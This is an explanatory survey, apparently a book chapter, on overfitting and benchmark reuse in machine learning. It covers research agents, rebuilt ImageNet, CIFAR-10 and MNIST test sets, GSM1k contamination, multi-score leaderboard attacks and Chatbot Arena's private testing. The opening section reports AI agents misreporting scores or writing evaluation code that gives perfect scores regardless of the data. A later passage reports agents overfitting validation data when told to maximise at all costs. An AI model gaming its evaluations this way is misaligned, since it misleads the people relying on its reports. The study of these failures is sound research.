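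*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents should search for better programs. Its best agent won a Kaggle medal in 47.7% of attempts on a smaller version of MLE-bench, up from 39.6% for the previous best. A follow-up paper, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), reports that choosing the earlier work's final programs by test score instead of validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of this difference is luck from selecting on the test set.

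A validation score can mislead an agent in several ways. If each program uses its own random validation split, a mediocre program can win by drawing an easy one. An agent may also report its score incorrectly, or find a way to raise it without improving the model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues observed bugs in agents' evaluation code that produced perfect scores regardless of the data. After that, the search could make no further progress.

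Their remedy takes evaluation out of the agent's hands:

1. Split the labelled data once at random, with 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final selection.
2. Let the agent train programs on the first part. A separate system runs each program on the search data and returns only its score.
3. When time runs out, choose the program with the best score on the selection data, which played no part in the search.

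They tested this on 30 Kaggle contests, measuring the percentage of human competitors that the agent outranked. When agents evaluated themselves, this was 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. With the new procedure, it was 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. The agent did better with the new procedure even though it had less data to train on.

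The separate selection data contributed little to the improvement. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead chose the final program by its score on the search data, the result was almost the same, and test-set performance kept improving with time. If the agent had been memorising quirks of the search data, choosing by that score should have given worse results as the search went on. They conclude that noisy and inconsistent evaluation caused most of the decline that earlier researchers blamed on overfitting. Because they removed the whole procedure at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from using one fixed split and how much from preventing bugs and false reports.

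After 24 hours, choosing by test score would have gained only about 4 more percentile points, and after 72 hours slightly less. Again, part of that gain is luck on the test set. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) likewise reports a small difference between two ideal guides for an agent's search. The guide with access to validation scores reached an average normalised score of 0.748, and the one with access to test scores reached 0.759. The unguided agent scored 0.684, so finding better programs could improve the score much more than switching from validation to test scores.

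Another approach is to average scores over several fixed splits. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) scored each program by its mean over five splits and submitted the selected programs to Kaggle only after the search ended. On 16 contests, its agent outranked an average of 71% of human teams, compared with 58% for an earlier agent using the same language model. Averaging reduces the influence of any one lucky split, but the agent can still adapt to all five through repeated use. That could inflate its internal scores but not its reported Kaggle ranks, because no Kaggle score influenced the search.

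Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power and test more programs. With 10,000 labelled examples, the agent would have only 1,000 for its search. If it tried 700 programs that were all 80% accurate, the highest scorer would appear about 4 percentage points more accurate than it was if the programs' errors were independent, or about 1.4 points if any two programs shared 90% of their errors. Tuning each program in response to the last score could add more.

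## New test sets for old benchmarks

On Kaggle, the private scores check for overfitting in every contest. Benchmarks such as ImageNet usually have no equivalent, because researchers use the same test set for years. Checking whether those scores are still accurate requires a fresh test set, meaning new data, made in the same way as the old, that no entrant has had feedback from. Researchers have made fresh test sets for photographs, handwritten digits and school mathematics problems. Scores fell on both kinds of image, but the order of the models barely changed. On the mathematics problems, scores fell much more for some developers' language models than for others.

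### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedures used to create two benchmarks, each of which had been in heavy use for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs from a larger collection called Tiny Images, with labels checked by paid students. Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images, matched the keywords behind each class, and had two graduate students on their own team check the labels under the original instructions. This gave them 2,000 new images.

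For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, as the original team had, and considered only those uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then viewed grids of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both sets. They picked ten new images for each of the 1,000 classes, with selection frequencies distributed like those of the originals.

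Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. In the team's first attempt, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had found drops of 4 to 10 points for a range of deep-learning models.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best in the study | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
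| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best in the study | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | VGG | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But the ranking of models hardly changed. The best model on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth-best came first, though both scored 72.2% on the new images.

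### Separating overfitting from distribution shift

Let S be the old test set and D its source, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its source. The increase in a model's error splits into three parts:

L_S′(f) − L_S(f) = [L_D(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_D′(f) − L_D(f)] + [L_S′(f) − L_D′(f)].

The first bracket is the score gap, where adaptive overfitting would appear. The second is distribution shift, and the third is the chance error of the new test set. With 10,000 new images, the chance error is at most about one point with 95% confidence and two points with 99.99% confidence, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop.

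Nobody can observe L_D or L_D′, so a single model's scores are not enough to distinguish overfitting from distribution shift. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. Researchers had developed the later ones with more years of feedback from the old test images. If that feedback had mainly led to overfitting, accuracy on the new images would have levelled off, as with private scores on Kaggle. Instead, each point gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

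Overfitting could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would probably take a random sample from the original source. Most of the 120 Kaggle contests studied by Roelofs and colleagues had such a sample. But equal inflation would be odd, because researchers had spent years improving deep networks on ImageNet, yet Fisher vectors, a method from before deep learning, lost 11.0 points on that benchmark, slightly more than the best model.

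### Why newer models lost less

The newer models' smaller losses may look like a sign that they cope better with unfamiliar images. Much of the pattern on CIFAR-10 has a simpler explanation, which follows from a model that Recht and colleagues use to illustrate their results. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution function from the voting attack. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

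Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Making all the images harder by the same amount reduces the number in the outer brackets equally for every classifier. But the curve Φ is almost flat near 100%, so the same reduction lowers a strong classifier's accuracy by fewer points. The fit on CIFAR-10 is close. A reduction of 0.45 lowers the best model's accuracy from 98.4% to 95.5% and that of random features from 85.6% to 73.1%.

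A steep slope is therefore weaker evidence against overfitting than it first appears, because slightly harder images would also produce one. The better evidence is that the reduction is about the same for old and new methods, since it would be larger for the later models if they had overfitted more. On ImageNet it rises slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best model. That could be a trace of overfitting, or the new images may differ from the old in ways that this simple model leaves out.

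### Bias in choosing the new images

Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people had selected the images caused most of the drop. To see how much selection matters, they built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and removed mislabelled images from each.

| Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
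|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of images changed the average by 14 points, about the same as the range across all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet. The first row is puzzling because the models did much worse on the matched images than on the originals. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched images should have been no harder.

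Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this to noise in estimating, from only ten workers, how often people in general would select an image. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr pool contained many poor matches. A Flickr photograph that scored 0.75 therefore probably had a true frequency below 0.75, while an ImageNet photograph with the same score was more likely to have one above it. Matching the two by score thus paired a harder Flickr image with an easier ImageNet one.

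The best of many noisy submissions looks better than it is for the same reason that a fair coin can look rigged. Suppose some coins always land heads and the rest are fair. After ten flips each, about one fair coin in 1,024 will have landed heads every time and will look identical to the rigged ones. Another ten flips would almost certainly expose it.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder for people to recognise. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the team paid workers more and screened them. The team found the same bias in Recht and colleagues' own data, where matching with five workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14.

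They then estimated how accurate the models would have been on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the originals. Using the uncorrected 40-worker averages reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those averages still contain some noise, and a statistical model that accounted for it reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. This remaining drop includes the combined effects of adaptive overfitting, distribution shift and any remaining bias. Unless the new images were easier in some other way, overfitting had inflated the average ImageNet score by a few points at most.

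The correction also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' arguments. It lowers the slope for ImageNet from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so gains on the old images now come with gains of about the same size on the new ones, rather than clearly larger ones. This is still what one would expect if overfitting were not growing.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a 1994 benchmark of handwritten digits, allows a cleaner test. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered them from the original US government collection by working out how the creators had cropped, resized and centred each image. They adjusted their software until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel. Nobody had to choose new images, so there was far less room for distribution shift.

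| Method | Error on the 10,000 official digits (%) | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Best model tested | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The reconstruction does not explain the higher errors, because LeNet-5 had an error of 0.81% on reconstructed versions of the official digits. Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use of the official test set had made the scores somewhat too good, but much less so than people had feared. The models ranked in almost the same order on the official and new test sets, and the same model came first on both.

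Even this small rise may not all be overfitting. The nearest-neighbours method, which labels a digit according to the most similar training examples, has little to tune, but its error rose by 0.24 points, nearly as much as LeNet-5's. That suggests the official digits were slightly easier. Half of them came from 48 Census Bureau employees with very clean handwriting, while the recovered set includes many other employees. In relative terms, though, LeNet-5's error rose by 32% and that of nearest neighbours by 8%, so some overfitting remains possible.

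Yadav and Bottou also explain why a ranking can stay reliable when the scores behind it do not. Suppose two classifiers get 200 and 170 of 10,000 digits wrong. They disagree on 50 digits, and the second is right on 40 of those. Luck on the other 9,950 digits affects both equally, so it cancels out. The second classifier's lead would be significant at the 95% level even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's error rate is 0.5 percentage points, more than the gap between the two classifiers. Both calculations assume the models were fixed in advance, so neither covers a deliberate attack.

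### Why reuse did little harm

These results may be mild because researchers ignore small changes in score, as Blum and Hardt suggest. Another possible reason, proposed by Mania and colleagues, is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images. If they had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. Shared mistakes leave less room for a lucky score, as with the variants of Baidu's system. By taking this overlap into account, Mania and colleagues could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models.

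At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, the errors of two models that agree on 85% of images have a correlation of about 0.6. By the formula used in that case, this reduces the gain from picking the luckiest model by about a third. Similarity may matter more when researchers try many variants of one design. In an automated search for CIFAR-10 networks, a random sample of the candidates agreed on 97.5% of images.

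Feldman and colleagues argue that test sets with more classes are harder to overfit. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are only two classes, but rules out just one possibility when there are 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. That helps explain why their attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 points. A follow-up, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), settled the theoretical question of how much overfitting is possible with a given number of classes.

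This cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 and MNIST have only ten classes, and many of the Kaggle contests with little overfitting had two. Mania and colleagues expect several such effects to work together.

### GSM1k and contaminated training data

GSM8k is a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021 and that became a standard test for language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked the scores with 1,205 newly commissioned problems, called GSM1k. People wrote all of them without help from a language model, and the team matched them to GSM8k in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

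They also checked that the new problems were no harder than those in GSM8k. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, the people picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

Some models lost up to 8 percentage points on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse, whatever their size, while the leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse, which suggests that their developers had worked more on raising the benchmark score than on improving mathematical ability. The overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but got more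 than half of GSM1k right.

The ImageNet models in Recht and colleagues' study were mostly trained on the same images, and the worry was that years of feedback had fitted them to the test set. For language models, a fresh test set is also needed to detect contamination, because their training data come largely from the web and may include the test questions with their answers. Limits on submissions and leaderboards like the Ladder cannot prevent contamination, since it can occur even if a developer never submits anything. Developers also use different training data, so one model may have been trained on many of the answers and another on none. Comparing the two on the same questions no longer cancels out the advantage.

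Contamination is also hard to identify from the scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8k test problems, as a sign that it had seen them in training. This likelihood had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the drop in accuracy on the new test set. Math-Shepherd, one of the models that overfitted most, was not especially likely to generate the problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the solutions indirectly, through a system that rewarded it for correct steps. The Llemma models barely overfitted, although their developers had found a few of the test problems in the training data. A developer can also inflate the score without any leak, by training on very similar problems or by releasing whichever version does best on the benchmark.

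The leading models may have done well on GSM1k because their developers kept the test problems out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

It is also hard to keep a new test set for language models out of their training data. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k from the public, but to test outside companies' models they had to send the questions to those companies' servers. They also promised to publish the test set by June 2025, after which new models could train on it. These problems are one reason for the later interest in private and regularly renewed tests.

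### Whether to trust rankings more than scores

Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings, rather than evaluations of individual models, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that the case for a new method largely depends on whether it beats the previous best.

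The image replications support Hardt. A slightly different choice of photographs could lower a model's ImageNet accuracy from 83% to 72%, but the better model usually remained better. The stability of the rankings also affects how to build a test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which describes the work of Hardt's department, reports that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect only one label per example. This is presumably because the same effort then covers more examples, which help to separate the models, while wrong labels lower all the models' scores.

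Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes Hardt calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

GSM1k shows that rankings can mislead when some models lose more points than others on new problems. Two models might both score 80% on GSM8k, for example, even though one would lose 8 points on new problems and the other would lose none. Rankings are more reliable than scores only if the models have had similar opportunities to learn the test. That was roughly true of ImageNet, but readers of a language-model leaderboard usually cannot check it, because many developers do not publish their training data. A hospital or bank that needs to know how often a model will be wrong also cannot learn this from a ranking, and needs an accurate score on data like its own.

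## Leaderboards with several scores at once

A hospital and a software company want different things from a language model, and a ranking by one average score may suit neither. Many benchmarks therefore report a score for each task, and some let users decide how much each score counts. Dynaboard, an early example, let users weight accuracy, robustness and efficiency. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a later prototype that lets users weight different kinds of prompt in Chatbot Arena's voting data and see how the ranking changes.

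In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi asked whether people can still safely reuse a test set when a leaderboard ranks entries by several scores. Blum and Hardt had suggested that reuse does little harm if researchers respond only to clear new records, as under the Ladder. But a leaderboard with many rankings has many more records to set, and developers can learn something about the hidden labels from each one.

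### Many ways to be best

In Allouah and Duchi's model, each submission has a profile, which lists its average loss on each of d criteria. Losses run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A weighting w gives each criterion a share of the total, with the shares adding up to 1, and a profile b then has the total score w·b. The paper gives an example with three profiles, which arrive in this order:

| Profile | Total with equal weights | Total with all weight on the second criterion |
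|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the third model does not beat the second, so a Ladder would hide its score. But for a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third model is the best so far by 0.3, so the leaderboard has to report its score.

If each record must beat the last by 0.1, a single ranking has room for at most 11. Frontier capacity is the corresponding limit when users can choose the weighting. It is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new profile beats all the earlier ones by at least a margin γ under some allowed weighting. In symbols, if W is the set of allowed weightings, the capacity M_W(d, γ) is the largest m for which there are profiles b₁, …, b_m and weightings w₂, …, w_m in W such that

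w_t·b_s − w_t·b_t ≥ γ for every t ≥ 2 and every s < t.

A leaderboard's capacity is the largest number of score profiles that can each become best in turn by at least a margin γ. With d criteria, the capacity is 1 + d⌊1/γ⌋ if users can look at only one criterion at a time, which grows linearly with d, but it grows exponentially if they can mix criteria freely. With 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi constructed 4,096 profiles that each become best in turn by at least 1/48, whereas a single total score allows only 49 at that margin.

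The construction places the profiles on a bowl-shaped surface. Each weighting corresponds to a flat sheet that touches the bowl from below at one point, and the profile at that point scores best under that weighting. Its lead over any other profile grows with the square of the distance between them, so the profiles need to be far apart. Error-correcting codes, designed to keep transmitted messages distinguishable, provide exponentially many well-separated points.

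### How much more data the leaderboard needs

The main theorem concerns the smallest test set with which a leaderboard can accurately report the best score so far under any weighting a user requests. For k submissions, at a fixed accuracy and confidence, its size in the worst case grows like

- log k, if the number of criteria d is fixed;
- √k, if d is at least C·log k, for some constant C.

Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The holdout data needed to answer k arbitrary adaptive queries also grows as √k, so with enough criteria the Ladder's advantage disappears. Between these two cases, the amount of holdout data needed rises exponentially with the number of criteria.

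The number of criteria does not have to be enormous to reach the √k rate, because the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14. Jung and colleagues sorted Chatbot Arena's prompts into 53 mid-level categories, and a leaderboard that let users weight each category might well reach that rate. But the theorem does not give a value for C, so we cannot tell from it which real leaderboards do.

The proof of the √k rate shows how to make the leaderboard answer an adaptive query in every round. Suppose an analyst wants to know μ_t, the true average of some quantity between −1 and 1, and chooses the quantity after seeing earlier answers. The analyst prepares a sequence of profiles b_t and weightings w_t that meets the condition for frontier capacity, and sets ρ = γ/4. Each round then has three steps:

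1. Submit a model whose loss on every criterion is (1 − 2ρ) times the matching entry of b_t, plus ρ(1 + μ_t).
2. Request the best score under w_t. The first part of the loss gives the new model a lead that the second part is too small to overturn, so the score reported is this model's.
3. Subtract the known part of the score and divide by ρ to recover μ_t. An error of ε in the reported score becomes an error of at most 4ε/γ in the answer.

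The analyst can continue until the submissions or the profiles run out. The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of criteria, d, so having d grow in proportion to log k provides enough profiles for all k rounds. By Steinke and Ullman's limit, answering m adaptive queries accurately requires a test set whose size grows at least as fast as √m.

The problem remains even if the leaderboard hides the scores and names only the best model. The analyst can submit two models with the same b_t, one with the unknown μ_t and the other with a known threshold in its place. The analyst learns from the winner whether μ_t is above or below the threshold, and can narrow it down by binary search with a few more comparisons.

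Allouah and Duchi also simulated the effect with coin-flip predictors and 2,000 test examples. After 4,096 submissions, a leaderboard with changing weightings had more than four times the error of one with a fixed weighting, although the predictors were the same.

### The Frontier Ladder

The log k rate for a fixed number of criteria comes from a new method, the Frontier Ladder. Running the original Ladder under whichever weighting a user has just requested would lose good models. Suppose the leaderboard holds a model with the profile (0, 1), where lower is better, and a model with the profile (1, 0) arrives while a user is asking about the first criterion. The leaderboard discards the new model because it is worse on that criterion, even though it is the better model for the next user, who asks about the second.

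The Frontier Ladder therefore considers every allowed weighting before it discards anything:

1. Compute the new model's profile on the hidden test set.
2. Find the weighting under which this profile beats the retained ones by the largest margin.
3. Compare that margin with a threshold, using random noise. If it falls short, discard the profile.
4. Otherwise, add noise to the profile and retain it.
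5. Report the best total among the retained profiles under the weighting the user requested.

Frontier capacity limits how often step 4 can happen, and the noise extends the idea of Hardt's Shaky Ladder to several criteria. Apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller dependence on d, the required test set size grows with the square root of the number of retained profiles. When the capacity is larger than k, it is better for an organiser to ignore the frontier's geometry and report every best score with noise, which requires about √k examples for any number of criteria.

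The guarantee has little practical use so far. For five criteria and an allowed error of 0.1, the paper's general bound on the number of retained profiles is about 10^13. The true capacity may be much smaller, but a bound this large doesn't improve on the √k method for any realistic number of submissions. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler methods could work with test sets of ordinary size.

Organisers could instead restrict the weightings. If the leaderboard ranks models on one criterion at a time, the √k rate applies only once there are about as many criteria as submissions. But then users who need a mixture of criteria cannot compare models properly. Organisers also cannot publish the full task scores, because anyone could use them to calculate the mixtures.

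### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the problem arises on real test data by attacking stored results from four benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench (which regularly replaces its questions) and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They split each benchmark's questions into a small set for planning the attack, a reused set that the leaderboard scored, and a held-out set for checking the results.

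The attack adapts the coin-flip voting attack. The attacker picks two good language models that fail on different questions; on HELM Capabilities these were xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. Each submission is a router, a randomly chosen rule that sends each question to one of the two models. The final router takes a majority vote among the random routers that scored well. Since the two models' answers already had scores, the researchers could test thousands of routers without running a language model. They allowed 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other three benchmarks.

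The experiment compared two kinds of feedback, both of which reveal less than most real leaderboards. With total feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's average score only if it set a new record. With profile feedback, it showed a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. On HELM Capabilities, total feedback revealed scores for an average of 2.2 random routers per trial, compared with 1,018 for profile feedback.

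The score gap is the largest difference, at any point in a trial, between the best total the leaderboard had shown and the best total on the held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile, in percentage points, over 250 random divisions of the questions. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the original models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Score gap, profile feedback | Score gap, total feedback | False winners, profile feedback | False winners, total feedback |
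|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95% | 49% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities with profile feedback, the router's average rank was 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones. The held-out rank is about what would be expected from a random mixture of the two models, which ranked third and seventh.

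The profile attack could use its feedback only if the leaderboard had shown the profiles of both original models. This happened in 93.2%, 88.4%, 99.2% and 100% of trials on the four benchmarks, in the order of the table. These figures equal the false-winner rates, so the attack apparently succeeded every time both profiles were shown.

Part of each score gap is chance variation between two sets of questions, so the gaps are less striking than they look. On HELM Lite, total feedback revealed almost no random routers, so the attacker learned very little, yet the gap was still 2 points. The difference between the two kinds of feedback, 2.5 to 8.5 points, is a better measure of what the task scores added.

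The attack was also easier than it would be on the full benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) limits each of its five tasks to 1,000 questions, and the attack used only about a quarter of the 3,987 available questions to score routers. Inflation from a voting attack shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would have been roughly half as large if the attack had used them all. At five submissions a day, one account would need 18 years to make 32,768 submissions and more than a year to make 2,048. But the false-winner rates under profile feedback rose quickly and then levelled off, so a stricter submission cap would not necessarily prevent false winners.

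On HELM Capabilities, hiding improvements of half a point or less cut the false-winner rate to 8.4% with total feedback. The rate was still 66.8% with profile feedback, where the improvement could occur under any weighting.

The same half-point gain is easier to get by luck when the attacker can choose how the tasks are weighted. Gaining half a point takes about six more right answers across 1,064 questions, but only two on a single task with about 200 questions. Organisers who report task scores would therefore need more questions per task or a stricter threshold than those who report only a total.

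### Whether ordinary developers run into the problem

These results weaken the Ladder explanation for benchmarks with many rankings. They are consistent with the reassuring evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet, where most entrants were trying to improve one score. They also don't show that developers of language models have overfitted in this way, because developers trying to build a good model don't submit thousands of random routers. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

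Recent studies of more ordinary behaviour have again found little overfitting, but they examined one score at a time. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared choosing the best combination on the test set with choosing it on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but in 20 of the 24 pairings of model design and benchmark reported in most detail, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods led to the same score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings.

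Model rankings barely changed when every model received the same test-set tuning. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should report such tuning openly. However, their experiment covers only picking the best of 30 random candidates, not a long process in which each score shapes the next attempt.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied such a process in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that built models for eight datasets over up to several hundred attempts. Validation scores stayed close to scores on unseen data throughout. Agents that were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best did as well as agents that saw the scores, which fits Blum and Hardt's account fairly well.

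Bertran and colleagues propose another explanation, that successful strategies are short. They had an agent summarise each new best model in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), then gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

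This explanation might also hold for benchmarks with several scores, because it depends on how simple the final strategy is rather than how much feedback the developer saw. Bertran and colleagues did not test this, since each of their agents worked on a single measure. They also found that whether agents overfit depends on the circumstances. When they gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 best-so-far models scored over 10% better on the validation data than on unseen data. Short summaries reproduced none of those 38 scores.

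Real models may also produce far fewer different winners than the theory allows. If a model that leads on one task usually leads on the others, changing the task weights will seldom change the winner. But this can't be assumed, because Jung and colleagues found that rankings on Chatbot Arena vary between kinds of prompt. To find out, researchers would have to trace which task scores guided the development of later models, then check on new questions whether the gains were real.

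## Private testing and selective submission on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by visitors' votes. It has no fixed test set to overfit, because visitors write new questions every day. But developers can test many versions of an unreleased model there under code names and release the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 such versions from Meta in the months before Llama 4's release. If 27 versions were equally good, luck alone would add about 22 points to the highest score. Real differences in how much voters like the versions can add more, and the researchers and the site's operators disagree about whether this additional gain counts as inflation.

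### From votes to scores

A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams. The method gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

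P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

Arena picks the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and Arena can compare two models that have never been matched against each other if a chain of opponents connects them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that Arena counts each tie as one win and one loss, and each decisive vote as two wins or two losses.

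The displayed score is 1000 + (400/ln 10)·β, plus a constant that keeps one reference model at a fixed score. Only differences between scores matter. A model with a 10-point lead over a rival should win 51.4% of the decisive votes between them, rising to 57% with a 50-point lead and 64% with a 100-point lead.

The scores are uncertain because each model gets a limited number of votes. After n votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 347/√n points. That is 11 points for 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, and 6.3 points for 3,000. Arena accounts for this uncertainty by ranking a model below only those whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

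### What a high rank is worth

Arena has no private score to correct its ranking later, so a developer can advertise a high rank as soon as it appears. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores. Nobody seems to have estimated the value of moving up one place, but developers do compete for first. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think Google could hardly have done this without testing several versions at once, since a new model takes much longer than a week to develop. Their explanation is plausible, though the timing is only indirect evidence.

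Arena earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, so its customers include the kind of company it ranks. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that sales reached an annual rate of $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. These sales do not show that payment affects the ranking, and the paid service began only in September 2025, after the events below.

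### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, entered the leaderboard in second place. Meta had given Arena a version "optimized for conversationality" and released a different one to the public, so users who tried Maverick were puzzled that it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Arena then published what Willison calls a "pseudo-apology" for letting this happen.

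Developers have good reason to prepare a special version of a model for Arena, because its voters prefer certain styles of answer. Willison notes that answers with bulleted lists, or of a particular length, tend to do better. A model tuned to those preferences can gain points without becoming more accurate or more useful for other work.

The second-place score may have been a fair measure of the version that voters saw, but it was misleading because nobody could download that version. More votes correct a score that is high by luck, but they would not have corrected this problem. The Maverick affair drew attention to Arena's private tests, and three weeks later Singh and colleagues published their study of them.

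### Counting the private models

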